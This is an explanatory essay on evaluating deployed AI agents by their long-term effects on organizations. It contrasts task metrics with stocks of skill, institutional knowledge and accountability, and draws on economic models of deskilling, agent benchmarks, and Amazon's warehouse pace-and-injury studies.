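# Evaluating Deployed AI Agents by Their Long-Term Effects on Organizations

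## What task metrics record and what they leave out

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a database, a browser or an email account, to carry out multi-step work with limited human direction. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer customers, write software and process applications. They usually judge an agent by task metrics, which are numbers that score single pieces of work. Examples include the minutes it took to resolve a support request, the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of code changes that reviewers merged into a product.

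Task metrics show whether an agent did a given piece of work, and at what speed or cost. Evaluating an agent by its long-term effects on an organization means asking how months or years of its work have changed what the whole organization can do, know or answer for, beyond the tasks the agent handles. These organizational effects can be good or bad, and a task metric may look the same in either case.

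### A claims agent in an insurance office

Suppose a home insurer has an office of twelve claims handlers, who together close about 200 claims a day. The company installs an agent that reads each policyholder's description, looks up the policy, requests missing documents and compares the repair quote with past prices. The agent then pays the claim, refuses it or passes it to a handler. Two months later, the office closes 500 claims a day. The manager puts "claims closed per day" at the top of the monthly report and renews the supplier's contract because of the increase. The task metric is now a key performance indicator (KPI), a metric that an organization chooses to manage by.

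The office could score its agent more carefully. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Sayed Ali and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the software company Writer, defines eleven metrics, and some of its worked examples concern insurance claims. Goal completion rate is the share of tasks completed successfully, so an agent that gets 84 of 100 claim reviews right scores 84%. The autonomy index is one minus the number of human interventions per step, so five interventions in a fifty-step audit give 0.9. Multi-step task resilience is the share of multi-step tasks in which the agent recovers from an early error without human correction. A business metric divides the value gained by the agent's running cost, so $15,000 of savings from $300 of computing gives 50.

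The white paper's scores for agent designs come from simulated data, so they are not evidence about real agents. Its metric definitions are still a fair sample of what a vendor thinks is worth measuring, and they cover much more than the number of claims closed. But they all describe the agent's own work. Even the resilience metric measures the agent's recovery from its own mistakes, not whether the office could carry on for a day with the agent switched off.

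That last matter concerns process resilience, the ability of a process to keep working, or to recover, when part of it fails or conditions change. If the supplier had an outage the morning after a storm, the office would have to handle urgent claims without the agent. Before the agent was deployed, twelve handlers could have worked through those claims by hand. Whether they can still do so two years later depends on how many of them remain and how recently each has settled a claim from start to finish. An agent can also make the office more resilient, since a storm that would have overwhelmed twelve people may be manageable for twelve people and an agent that works through the night.

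Institutional knowledge is what an organization knows, through its people, routines and records, about how and why its work is done. Some of the claims office's knowledge is in the manual, and some is in the memory of a handler with twenty years' service, who knows that one roofing firm bills for a whole new roof after every hailstorm and that a lost court case led to an odd exception in the flood rules. If the agent takes over all roofing claims, new handlers may never learn to spot that firm. But if the agent records its reasons for every decision and the office keeps them in searchable form, new handlers can look up the last forty disputed roofs, which they could not do before.

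Task metrics also leave out accountability. An organization is accountable for a decision when an identifiable person or body can explain it, correct it and bear its consequences. Suppose the agent refuses a claim and the policyholder calls. If the handler can only read out the agent's summary, and the manager replies that the supplier wrote the rule, the policyholder has reached nobody who can answer for the refusal. If a named handler can open a full record of the decision and reverse it the same afternoon, the policyholder may be better off than under the old system, in which explanations depended on what staff happened to remember. In both cases, the refused claim adds one to the day's total.

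### Flows and stocks

Economists and accountants separate flows from stocks. A flow is a quantity per period, such as a month's wages. A stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment, such as the balance of a savings account. Claims closed per day is a flow. The number of people in the office who can settle a difficult claim unaided is a stock, and so is its collection of usable records. The two are connected, because a stock changes only through what flows into it and out of it:

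stock next year = stock this year + additions − losses

The office starts with twelve capable handlers. Before the agent is deployed, two handlers leave each year and two trainees reach the required standard, so the number stays at twelve. Suppose the agent takes over the routine claims on which trainees used to learn. If two handlers still leave each year but no trainee reaches the standard, the number falls to six after three years. If the agent's written explanations instead help trainees learn faster, so that three qualify each year, the number rises to fifteen over the same period. In both cases, the office closes 500 claims a day throughout.

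These numbers are made up, and how often real organizations resemble either version is an empirical question. But even a more precise daily count would not distinguish the office with six capable handlers from the office with fifteen. Adding up the daily counts does not help either. At 500 claims a day and 250 working days a year, an office closes 375,000 claims in three years, but that total measures past output and has no fixed relation to present ability. Some dashboards do include a stock, most often the backlog of open claims. But a backlog measures waiting work, and an office can reduce it to zero while also losing its capacity to do that work without the agent.

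Task metrics count flows because flows are easy to record and to credit to the agent. The software that runs the agent logs when each task begins and ends, so the count takes little effort and is ready the same day. A loss of skill in the office doesn't appear in the log. The office tends to discover how much skill it has when it needs it, for instance when a key handler resigns or a court asks for reasons. To find out sooner, it would have to take people off their work and test them. Task metrics are also useful, because a buyer has to choose between agents before anyone has used them for three years, and an agent that gets claims wrong is unlikely to do the office much good however long it stays. But it is a mistake to treat the flow as a measurement of the office's stock of skill.

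### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents can now do more than small jobs, which alone would probably change an organization's stocks rather little. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues, introduced a test of the same name that gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. The AI developer Anthropic announced a new model on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a score of 41.3% for that model at a high effort setting, compared with 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, from its competitor OpenAI.

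METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's evaluators first time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can work alone. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI research and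 development are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. METR's original measurements had shown horizons doubling every four months, and the update found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

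METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

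Both tests score single tasks, however long. The Remote Labor Index ends when a project is delivered. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so that they are fair to both people and agents, and it compares an agent to a new hire or a freelancer with little background. METR notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with existing code. Its test therefore leaves out, by design, much of what the claims office means by experience.

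Models also perform worse on less clearly defined tasks. According to Newsroom America, they remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding, and OpenAI found that its models did less well on real tasks set by its employees than on the tasks in METR's original set, which were easier to do and to check. That gap may close, but even perfect scores on all these tests would not show how three years of an agent's work affect the office around it.

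### What published evaluations measure

How far do researchers look beyond the single task? The most direct count comes from Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025), in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*. They searched for papers from January 2023 to April 2025 that proposed or applied a way of evaluating agents. Two reviewers independently screened 138 papers and agreed on 85% of them, and a third reviewer settled the rest. This left 84 papers, from universities and from industry. The reviewers then marked each paper yes or no on four kinds of measurement:

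- technical, such as task success, accuracy or speed (83% of papers);
- safety and governance, such as robustness or compliance with rules (53%);
- human-centered, such as users' trust or the agent's fit with their workflow (30%);
- economic, such as cost savings or return on investment (30%).

Only 15% of the papers had both technical and human-centered measurements, and about four papers (5%) followed anything over time.

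These percentages are best treated as rough. The review reports technical metrics in 83% of papers overall, but in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers, and an overall share cannot be lower than both of its parts. The published coding checklist has no item for longitudinal measurement, so readers cannot tell how papers were chosen for the 5%. Search terms such as "benchmark" and "metric" probably tilted the sample towards technical work. The review covers only published work, and Jafari Meimandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies' private evaluations may look different. Still, four papers in 84 is so few that the count would have to be very wrong for longitudinal measurement to be common. The review's date is a more serious limit. Its sample closes in April 2025, four months before METR published its figure for GPT-5, so it describes how researchers evaluated a much weaker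 generation of agents.

As a remedy the review proposes a combined score with four parts: technical (T), human-centered (H), temporal (R) and contextual (C), the last of which includes compliance and economic effects. Each part runs from 0 to 1. For high-stakes uses the suggested weights are

U = 0.3T + 0.25H + 0.2R + 0.25C

where current practice, in the reviewers' account, puts nearly all the weight on T. The proposal at least gives time a place, as do other frameworks for evaluating AI in use, CIRCLE among them. But a weighted sum allows one part to make up for another. An agent with full marks on the other three parts and zero on the temporal part would still score 0.8. The temporal part is also mostly about the agent, for example whether its accuracy drifts as conditions change, although it does include how quickly users learn to work with it.

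*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, August 2026) distinguishes three levels of evaluation, a division that is more useful here. The last column below applies them to the invented claims office.

| Level | Question | Typical measures | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Does the agent reach a specified end state that others can check? | Full or partial completion, respect for constraints, recovery, failure | Share of claims decided correctly |
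| System efficiency | What does the result cost to run? | Time, memory, tool calls, money, retries | Minutes and computing cost per claim |
| Organizational value | Does the deployment improve work after counting all the effort of setup and control? | Supervision, rework, maintenance, decision quality, service outcomes, expected harm from errors | Hours that handlers spend on checking, complaints, wrongful refusals |

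An experiment by Salman and colleagues shows why one level cannot substitute for another. They ran two open-source agents, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on the same 100 tasks. OpenClaw completed 31 and NanoBot 25, a difference that could be due to chance. On a subset of 23 tasks with closer measurement, each completed six, but OpenClaw took about three times as long and used about nineteen times as much memory. A buyer who looked only at completions would have missed these differences. Both agents ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, so the low completion rates don't show how well current agents perform. Salman and colleagues did not measure organizational value, which they leave to field studies.

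Statements about productivity belong at the level of organizational value, and an office that measured everything in that row would know far more than one that only counted closed claims. But most of the row can be filled in with monthly flows, such as hours of supervision, claims reworked, and complaints received. The claims office could subtract all of these from its gains and find a real surplus every month for three years, while its stock of capable handlers fell from twelve to six. To detect that decline, it would have to measure the stock at least twice, once before the agent arrives and again after long use. It would also need to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened in the same office without the agent, because handlers retire and trainees fail to qualify even in offices that have never used an agent.

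## Why high task scores can accompany organizational decline

Economists have modeled several ways an office's output could rise while its stock of skill falls. Their models also show when this should not happen.

### Effort moves to the measured duty

The oldest of these explanations concerns human workers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output. They argue that most jobs include several duties, that employers can measure only some of them, and that rewarding one draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Factory workers on piece rates may produce more but wear out the machines.

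In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides limited attention between a measured duty and an unmeasured one, and an hour of either is equally tiring. On a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to prefer either duty and will follow the employer's wishes. If the employer pays any bonus on the measured duty, however small, the worker will spend every hour on it. So if the job is worthless without the unmeasured duty, the best bonus is zero.

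Duties do not always compete so directly. When the employer can measure the first duty without error and cannot measure the second at all, the best bonus rate for the first is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the first and second duties. C₁₂ is how much effort on one duty makes effort on the other harder for the worker, and C₂₂ is how quickly the second duty gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the duties compete, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller than B₁. If work on one duty makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

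An AI agent can change the sign of C₁₂. In the claims office, trainees used to learn by sitting beside a handler who was closing a routine claim, so the handler could close claims and train people at the same time. Once the agent closes the routine claims, training takes separate hours in which the handler closes no claims. The same KPI that did no harm before the deployment could then discourage training.

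Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to assets whose value is hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit reward for sales or profit. Unlike a franchisee, a salaried manager who neglects the restaurant does not bear the loss in its long-term value, so the company avoids giving the manager a strong incentive to increase short-term sales. The skill of a claims office is such an asset, because it belongs to the company in practice and accountants do not measure its value.

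The theory also gives a reason to use agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. An insurer could have the agent close routine claims, judge it by its measured results, and pay handlers a fixed wage to train newcomers and settle unusual claims. This works only if the insurer stops judging handlers by how many claims they close.

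Goodhart's law describes a related failure, in which a measure loses its meaning. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before the agent was deployed, a handler who closed many claims was probably skilled, so the manager could use the count as a rough sign of skill. Now a handler can reach the same count by approving whatever the agent proposes, so the count is still accurate but no longer indicates skill.

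### The Augmentation Trap

Skill can decline even when nobody games a number. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a decision-maker who chooses how much of a worker's task to do with an AI tool, and who knows exactly what this will do to the worker's skill. The worker's output at any moment is

output = (1 − u)S + u(α + βS − γu)

Here u is the share of the work done with the tool, from 0 to 1, and S is the worker's skill. The first part of the formula represents unaided work. In the second part, α is the gain the tool gives any user, regardless of skill, and βS is a gain that grows with the user's skill. The γ term makes each further increase in use less valuable than the last. Software that fills in standard letters has a high α and a low β. A diagnostic aid has a high β if catching its errors takes an experienced doctor.

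Skill depends on practice:

change in S per year = κ × [S̄(1 − u) − S]

S̄ is the worker's potential skill, and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. Skill approaches S̄ in a worker who never uses the tool and 60% of S̄ in one who uses it for 40% of the work. At κ = 0.3, a worker who stops using the tool recovers half of the lost skill in about 2.3 years.

Caosun and Aral illustrate their main results with a worker whose potential is 1, a γ of 0.15, a κ of 0.3 and a decision-maker who discounts the future at 10% a year. If α and β are both 1, it is optimal to use the tool for 83% of the work. Output immediately jumps from 1 to 1.73, while skill starts to fall toward 0.17. After about seven years, output drops below its original level, and it eventually settles at 0.90. The decision-maker foresees this decline but adopts the tool anyway, because at a 10% discount rate the early gains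 are worth more than the permanent loss. Caosun and Aral call this outcome steady-state loss.

Caosun and Aral reserve the word "trap" for cases in which the person who chooses how much to use the tool does not bear all the harm, and the worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than without the tool. The usual cause is that the person choosing has a short time horizon. In one of their examples (α = 0.8, β = 1.3), a worker planning a ten-year career would use the tool for 14% of the work, but a manager who expects to stay three years sets the level at 26%. The worker's skill then settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86. The manager benefits from the rise in output and has left by the time the skill is missed. They note that the same conflict can arise between managers and long-term shareholders, in which case the company loses.

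Depending on α and β, a deployment falls into one of five regimes.

| Regime | Best use of the tool | Long-run output compared with no AI | Example given by Caosun and Aral |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Non-adoption | None | Same | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| II. Augmentation, worse off | Part of the work | Lower | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting |
| III. Automation, worse off | All of the work | Lower | Customer service scripting |
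| IV. Augmentation, better off | Part of the work | Higher | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
| V. Automation, better off | All of the work | Higher | Data entry, templated correspondence |

Caosun and Aral use these examples as illustrations and did not measure α or β in any of the jobs. They stress that the regime depends on how an organization fits the tool into its work. A programmer who accepts whatever the tool writes gets little from β, while one who uses the same tool but checks and reshapes each suggestion gets much more. But output rises at first with adoption in all four regimes, so a manager cannot tell from an output metric which one the office is in.

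An organization could belong in regime V by its output and still have lost its process resilience, so the regime deserves more suspicion than its label suggests. In the earlier example with α at 1.2, the tool does all the work, output settles at 1.05 and the worker's skill falls to zero. This is a gain in the model, which puts no value on skill held in reserve because its tool never has an outage and no court ever asks for reasons.

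When β is below 1, a workforce in the model can also split in two. The least skilled people gain most from the tool, so they use it most and lose skill fastest, which makes them rely on it even more. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, everyone has the same potential of 5, but people who start below about 1.67 fall to zero, while those who start above it reach 5. If the manager's horizon is slightly shorter, the threshold rises and more people start below it. Those people would mostly be juniors, whom the organization expects to become its next generation of experts.

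Caosun and Aral suggest ways to reduce skill loss. A law firm can have associates write their own analysis before they see the AI version, which raises β but somewhat reduces current output. A company can tie part of a manager's bonus to how skilled the manager's staff are several years later. In the model, warning people about skill loss does little because the decision-maker already knows about it.

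### How a better tool can lower output

Caosun and Aral assume that using the tool displaces practice. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, instead start with a person who decides how hard to work. Skill and AI assistance do part of the job, and the person adds effort until more is no longer worthwhile. If assistance increases, the person reduces their effort by the same amount. At a fixed level of skill, more assistance therefore never lowers output, and it raises output once skill and assistance alone produce more than the person would have aimed for.

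The problem arises when skill depends on effort. In the model, people move up a level of skill at a rate λ, which increases with their effort, and drop down a level at a constant rate μ. With two levels, the share of skilled people settles at λ / (λ + μ). When the tool reduces the effort people make, λ falls, and so does this share.

In an invented example, skilled workers produce 10 units a day and unskilled workers produce 6. Each month, 30% of the unskilled become skilled, and 10% of the skilled leave or go out of practice. The skilled share settles at 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%, and average output is 9.0 units. The company then deploys an agent that adds 2 units to everyone's output, raising the average to 11.0. But the agent also takes over the work people learned from, so only 2% of the unskilled now become skilled each month. The skilled share drifts toward 0.02 / 0.12, or about 17%. The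 table shows average output over time under this agent and under a better one that adds 4 units.

| Time since deployment | Skilled share | Output, agent adds 2 | Output, agent adds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75% | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| 6 months | 44% | 9.75 | 11.75 |
| 12 months | 29% | 9.17 | 11.17 |
| 24 months | 19% | 8.78 | 10.78 |
| Settled | 17% | 8.67 | 10.67 |

With the weaker agent, output doesn't fall below its original level until the sixteenth month, so a review after one year would still show a gain. With the better agent, output never falls below that level, although the workforce loses just as much skill. To break even, an agent must add 2.33 units, which is the drop in the share of skilled workers (58 percentage points) multiplied by the 4 extra units a skilled worker produces. If an agent adds more than 3 units, output can never fall below the original 9.0, even if nobody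 learns anything again, because an unskilled worker using the agent already produces more than that. But if either agent were switched off after the skill mix had settled, the workforce would produce 6.67.

The example fixes the drop in learning by hand, whereas Aouad and colleagues derive it from effort and find the exact condition for a decline. It applies in the range where unskilled people still make an effort and skilled people no longer need to. There the unskilled respond to a better tool by easing off and produce the same as before, so the tool raises output only by increasing the lead of the skilled, G. A small improvement in the tool lowers average output if

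(percentage fall in λ) × μ / (λ + μ) > percentage rise in G

The left side is the percentage fall in the skilled share, so output declines when that share shrinks faster than skilled workers' lead grows. This can happen only if learning is sensitive to effort and people lose skill fast enough. If the rate of skill loss, μ, is close to zero, nearly everyone ends up skilled however slowly they learn, and a better tool only helps. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the problem more with new and advanced skills than with basic ones. Even where the condition holds, output falls only over a middle range of tool quality. Once the tool is so good that nobody makes an effort, learning cannot drop any further, and each improvement raises output again.

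The result resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the total. In the invented example, the weaker agent makes every worker more productive, skilled or unskilled, but average productivity still falls from 9.0 to 8.67 because so many people have moved into the unskilled group. A careful analyst who compared workers only within each skill level would find a gain of 2 units in both groups and conclude that the deployment was a success.

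Aouad and colleagues describe a second route to decline that involves no loss of skill. It can arise when a tool sometimes fails and people have to decide how hard to work before they know whether it has. A tool that does more when it works gives them a reason to do less, and nothing makes up for their missing effort when it fails. In a simple case of their model, a beginner working alone does the whole job, which takes effort worth a fifth of its value. Given a tool that can also do the whole job but works only 75% of the time, the beginner keeps working and the job always gets done. If the tool's reliability rises to 90%, the beginner stops working, so the job gets done 10 percentage points less often even though the tool's own score has risen by 15 points.

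This second effect depends on how the returns to effort change as effort increases, and it disappears if people can check the tool's work and then adjust. But checking takes skill, and Aouad and colleagues show that if only skilled people can check well, a workforce may split into a high-skill and a low-skill group, much as in Caosun and Aral's model.

### The productivity J-curve

Early figures can also be misleadingly low. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) studies general purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which spread through the whole economy and force companies to reorganize. A company that adopts one has to redesign its processes, train its staff and write new software. This work takes time away from ordinary output, and almost none of it appears on the balance sheet as an asset. Measured productivity is therefore too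 low while the company is making these changes, and too high later, when the unrecorded assets start to raise output. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, like a J.

They express the error as a formula, which for a single type of investment is

true growth − measured growth = (v − 1) × i × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Suppose each dollar of recorded investment creates three dollars of total value, including the unrecorded training and reorganization that go with it, and recorded investment is 2% of output. If investment grows by 30% a year and the capital stock by 10%, the statistics understate productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points. If investment stops growing while the capital stock still grows by 10%, they overstate it by 0.4 points. The error is zero when the two grow at the same rate.

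This effect can be large. In the 2021 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure once adjusted for the unrecorded assets that accompany computers and software. They infer the value of those assets from stock prices, so the estimate relies on investors having valued the companies correctly.

The productivity dip can also be real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found significant productivity losses after companies adopted industrial AI, followed by gains in the medium term. The paper attributes the losses to costly adjustment and not only to mismeasurement, because unfinished goods piled up and companies bought robots and cut staff. Early adopters that got through the initial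 losses later grew faster on average, but that average is a poor guide to the chances of a company that is just starting, because it leaves out the companies that did not get through. The data also predate today's agents.

For AI in general, the productivity dip at the start of the J-curve may already be ending. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of the evidence up to March 2026, at first suggested that the J-curve might explain why gains in controlled studies had not appeared in national statistics. After a large upward revision of the American figures, Imas concluded that the gains were starting to show, though it was too early for agents to have contributed much.

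In a claims office, the J-curve might begin with three of the twelve handlers spending six months writing down the unwritten rules, cleaning up old records and correcting the agent's mistakes. Closed claims would fall at first, and a manager who judged the project by that number might cancel it just before its benefits appeared. The J-curve and the Augmentation Trap both result from a stock that the figures leave out, which is growing in the J-curve and shrinking in the trap.

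### Which assumptions decide the outcome

Both models of decline depend on people learning less when a machine does the work. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model excludes tools that teach, and that a programmer who stops writing routine code may become better at system design. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a precedent for this hopeful view, meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculator use improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. But schools usually decide when pupils get calculators and what they must first learn without them, and few offices introduce agents as carefully. Direct tests of deskilling among workers are better evidence on whether people learn less than the calculator studies or the models are.

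An organization can also break the link between learning and daily work. Aouad and colleagues show that their first paradox disappears when the rate of learning does not depend on effort at the task. A company comes close to that if it sets aside time for trainees to work on real claims with the agent switched off, however large the backlog.

A second assumption concerns α, the agent's strength relative to the skill it displaces. Caosun and Aral hold α fixed, but METR's measurements suggest that agents are improving very quickly, so a better agent might erase the losses the models describe before they fully occur. However, a better agent does not always help. In the example with β = 1, output settles at 0.96 when α is 0.8, at 0.90 when α is 1.0, and at 1.05 when α is 1.2. The second agent is better than the first but leaves the organization worse off because people use it much more. β can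 also change, and Caosun and Aral expect it to fall as users get used to a tool and stop questioning it.

The J-curve applies only if the organization is building something. A drop in output shows only that a deployment is taking up time, which a badly run project does too. Imas summarizes a study of more than 12,000 European firms by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, who estimate that AI adoption raised labor productivity by 4% on average. Each additional percentage point that firms spent on training their workforce added 5.9 percentage points to the gain, and each point spent on software and data infrastructure added 2.4. The survey covers 2019 to 2024, so it mostly concerns older tools, but it fits the idea that the gains depend on investments a company can easily leave out.

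The same office can meet the conditions of both theories. It may be building a searchable record of every disputed roof while its trainees no longer learn to judge one, and its output will not show the net effect for years. The rate at which trainees qualify gives an earlier signal. In the invented example, 7.5% of the workforce became skilled in an ordinary month before the agent arrived, and 0.5% did in the first month after. Average output took more than a year to fall below its starting level.

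## Evidence from algorithmic management of human workers

The models of skill loss show that output can rise while skills decline, but not how often this happens in real companies. AI agents are too new for there to be many long-term records of their use. Employers have much more experience with algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor or evaluate human workers. They have used it to manage large workforces by task metrics for years, and in a few cases researchers or the companies themselves have also measured outcomes that those metrics did not cover.

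### From scan to sanction

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research from several disciplines on software that manages workers. It describes three functions, each of which employers carry out in two ways.

| Function | How software performs it | Example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Recommending, restricting | Uber's app did not show drivers a passenger's destination until they accepted the ride |
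| Evaluation | Recording, rating | A warehouse's handheld scanners logged lateness and fruitless searches, and turned them into a score for each worker |
| Discipline | Replacing, rewarding | The freelance platform Upwork closed the accounts of people who kept bidding for projects without winning any |

Foremen and time clocks used to do much of what management software does now. Kellogg and colleagues argue that software differs because it collects more kinds of data, responds immediately and is often impossible for workers to understand. It can also dismiss people automatically, a practice that the EU's Platform Work Directive restricts.

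Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented example, largely because of *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee. In a warehouse with robots, a picker stands at a workstation, takes items from shelves that the robots bring, and scans each one. The software uses the scans to calculate the picker's items per hour, average seconds between scans, and idle time. Pickers told the committee that Amazon expected 350 to 450 items an hour, or one every eight to ten seconds. Many workers can see their own figures on a screen, and some can also see their rank among colleagues.

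Each week, the system compares people who do the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may receive a warning, and repeated warnings lead to dismissal, although Amazon told the committee that this happens very rarely. Workers can also receive warnings for idle time. In December 2023, one worker had 48 idle minutes on record and explained that they had gone to the restroom several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, and gave a written warning for the other 34.

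Some workers will always be in the slowest 5%, however fast everyone works. In 2020, Amazon warned these workers only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less, but the committee could not establish whether that condition still applies. Amazon replied that it bases its expectations on what the team at each site achieves, so it asks only for what the vast majority already do. This is a reasonable safeguard against impossible targets, but it cannot show whether people can keep up the pace for years, because workers who have left with back injuries no longer count toward the average.

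### Amazon's studies of pace and injury

The Senate report is one side's critical account of Amazon. The company gave the committee only 285 documents, and much of the other evidence comes from workers who chose to come forward. The most useful evidence in the report is Amazon's own research.

Amazon began Project Soteria in 2020 to explain an unexpected drop in warehouse injuries, which had fallen to 40% below their 2019 level at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Amazon had just stopped monitoring work rates, paused automatic warnings for slowness and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. The Soteria team analyzed more than 4 million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 variables that might explain the drop. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. For an average full-time employee, every 15 additional hours of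 flexible time off cut the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

The team asked to extend the pause in warnings while it continued its research, and apparently also to test more generous time off. Senior managers refused and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". Amazon did narrow the warnings to the slowest 3% in October 2020 but later went back to 5%.

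Soteria's evidence has an obvious weakness, because the pandemic changed customer orders, staffing and much else in the same weeks, and no warehouses kept the warnings to serve as a comparison. Austin Nichols, an Amazon economist, later testified that the team had failed to control for other causes. The warnings also may not have caused the doubling of risk that followed them, since a worker whose shoulder already hurts may slow down, receive a warning and then report the injury.

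A second Amazon team, Core AI, reviewed Soteria's work in 2022 and reached the opposite conclusion. It found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injuries, and reported that faster workers had fewer injuries. It suggested that some workers were both slower and more "frail". But Core AI compared speed and injury only on the same day and could not follow individuals over time. One worker told the committee that he had picked 212 items an hour before he injured his shoulder, and could manage only 55 several months later. Core AI's analysis would have counted him as a slow worker after the injury. Core AI acknowledged this problem and that it had no data on the speeds workers were supposed to reach.

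A small trial avoided some of these difficulties by changing the work. From April to June 2021, Soteria had pickers at a warehouse in Washington State spend at least a quarter of each shift on another job. Musculoskeletal disorders, such as strained backs and shoulders, fell by half. The pick rate dropped from 300 to 260 an hour at first but ended the trial higher than it began, so a manager who looked only at the first weeks would have seen only a loss of output. The trial covered one building for three months, which makes it weak evidence. The committee found no sign that Amazon made the program permanent, although the company says it has introduced some form of job rotation.

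Project Elderwand, around 2021, shows how the choice of metric can determine what a company learns from a pilot. Its staff calculated that a picker should handle no more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift to limit the risk of back injury, while the average was 2,398. They estimated that the limit would cut the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%, which is suspicious because the number of items would fall by exactly the same percentage. They also estimated that every additional 100 items raises the risk by 0.7% to 0.9%, which implies that the limit would lower it by only 3% or 4%.

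A proper trial could have shown which estimate was closer. Elderwand's planners instead proposed a "pre-pilot" of software that would make people take breaks when they worked too fast. They would judge its success mainly by how much it disrupted operations, and they acknowledged that the sample was too small to detect any effect on injuries. Amazon now says the pilot showed that the breaks were ineffective. But an Amazon witness testified that the software had been unable to enforce the limit, so the pilot did not test whether fewer repetitions prevent injuries.

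Amazon rejects the whole Senate report. It calls the Soteria paper unsound and says the company never used it. It reports that between 2019 and 2023 its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% and its rate of injuries causing at least one missed day of work fell by 75%, while deliveries became faster. The committee counters that Amazon's warehouses still recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon prefers to compare itself with other warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees. Both sides' figures can be right, because Amazon's injury rate could fall and still be above the industry average. Amazon attributes its faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, so the fall in injuries over the same period does not settle whether a picker's pace causes injuries.

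Washington State cited Amazon over its pace of work, but in July 2024 a judge found that the state lacked sufficient evidence, according to Amazon's account in Insurance Journal (2024). That October, the state's appeals board upheld the dismissal of four citations and ruled that Amazon had not put its workers at increased risk, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024). HR Grapevine's *Courtroom win for Amazon over safety, but Superior Court appeal coming* (2024) reported that the dispute would continue. The internal studies give good reason to suspect, but do not prove, that pace targets cause injuries at Amazon.

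### A shrinking pool of recruits

Targets of this kind may also use up the local supply of people willing to work for the company. *Leaked Amazon memo warns the company is running out of people to hire* (Del Rey, Recode, June 2022) describes a leaked internal forecast from mid-2021. Amazon's researchers expected the company to exhaust its available US labor supply by 2024 if it carried on as before. They expected this to happen in Phoenix by the end of 2021 and in California's Inland Empire a year later.

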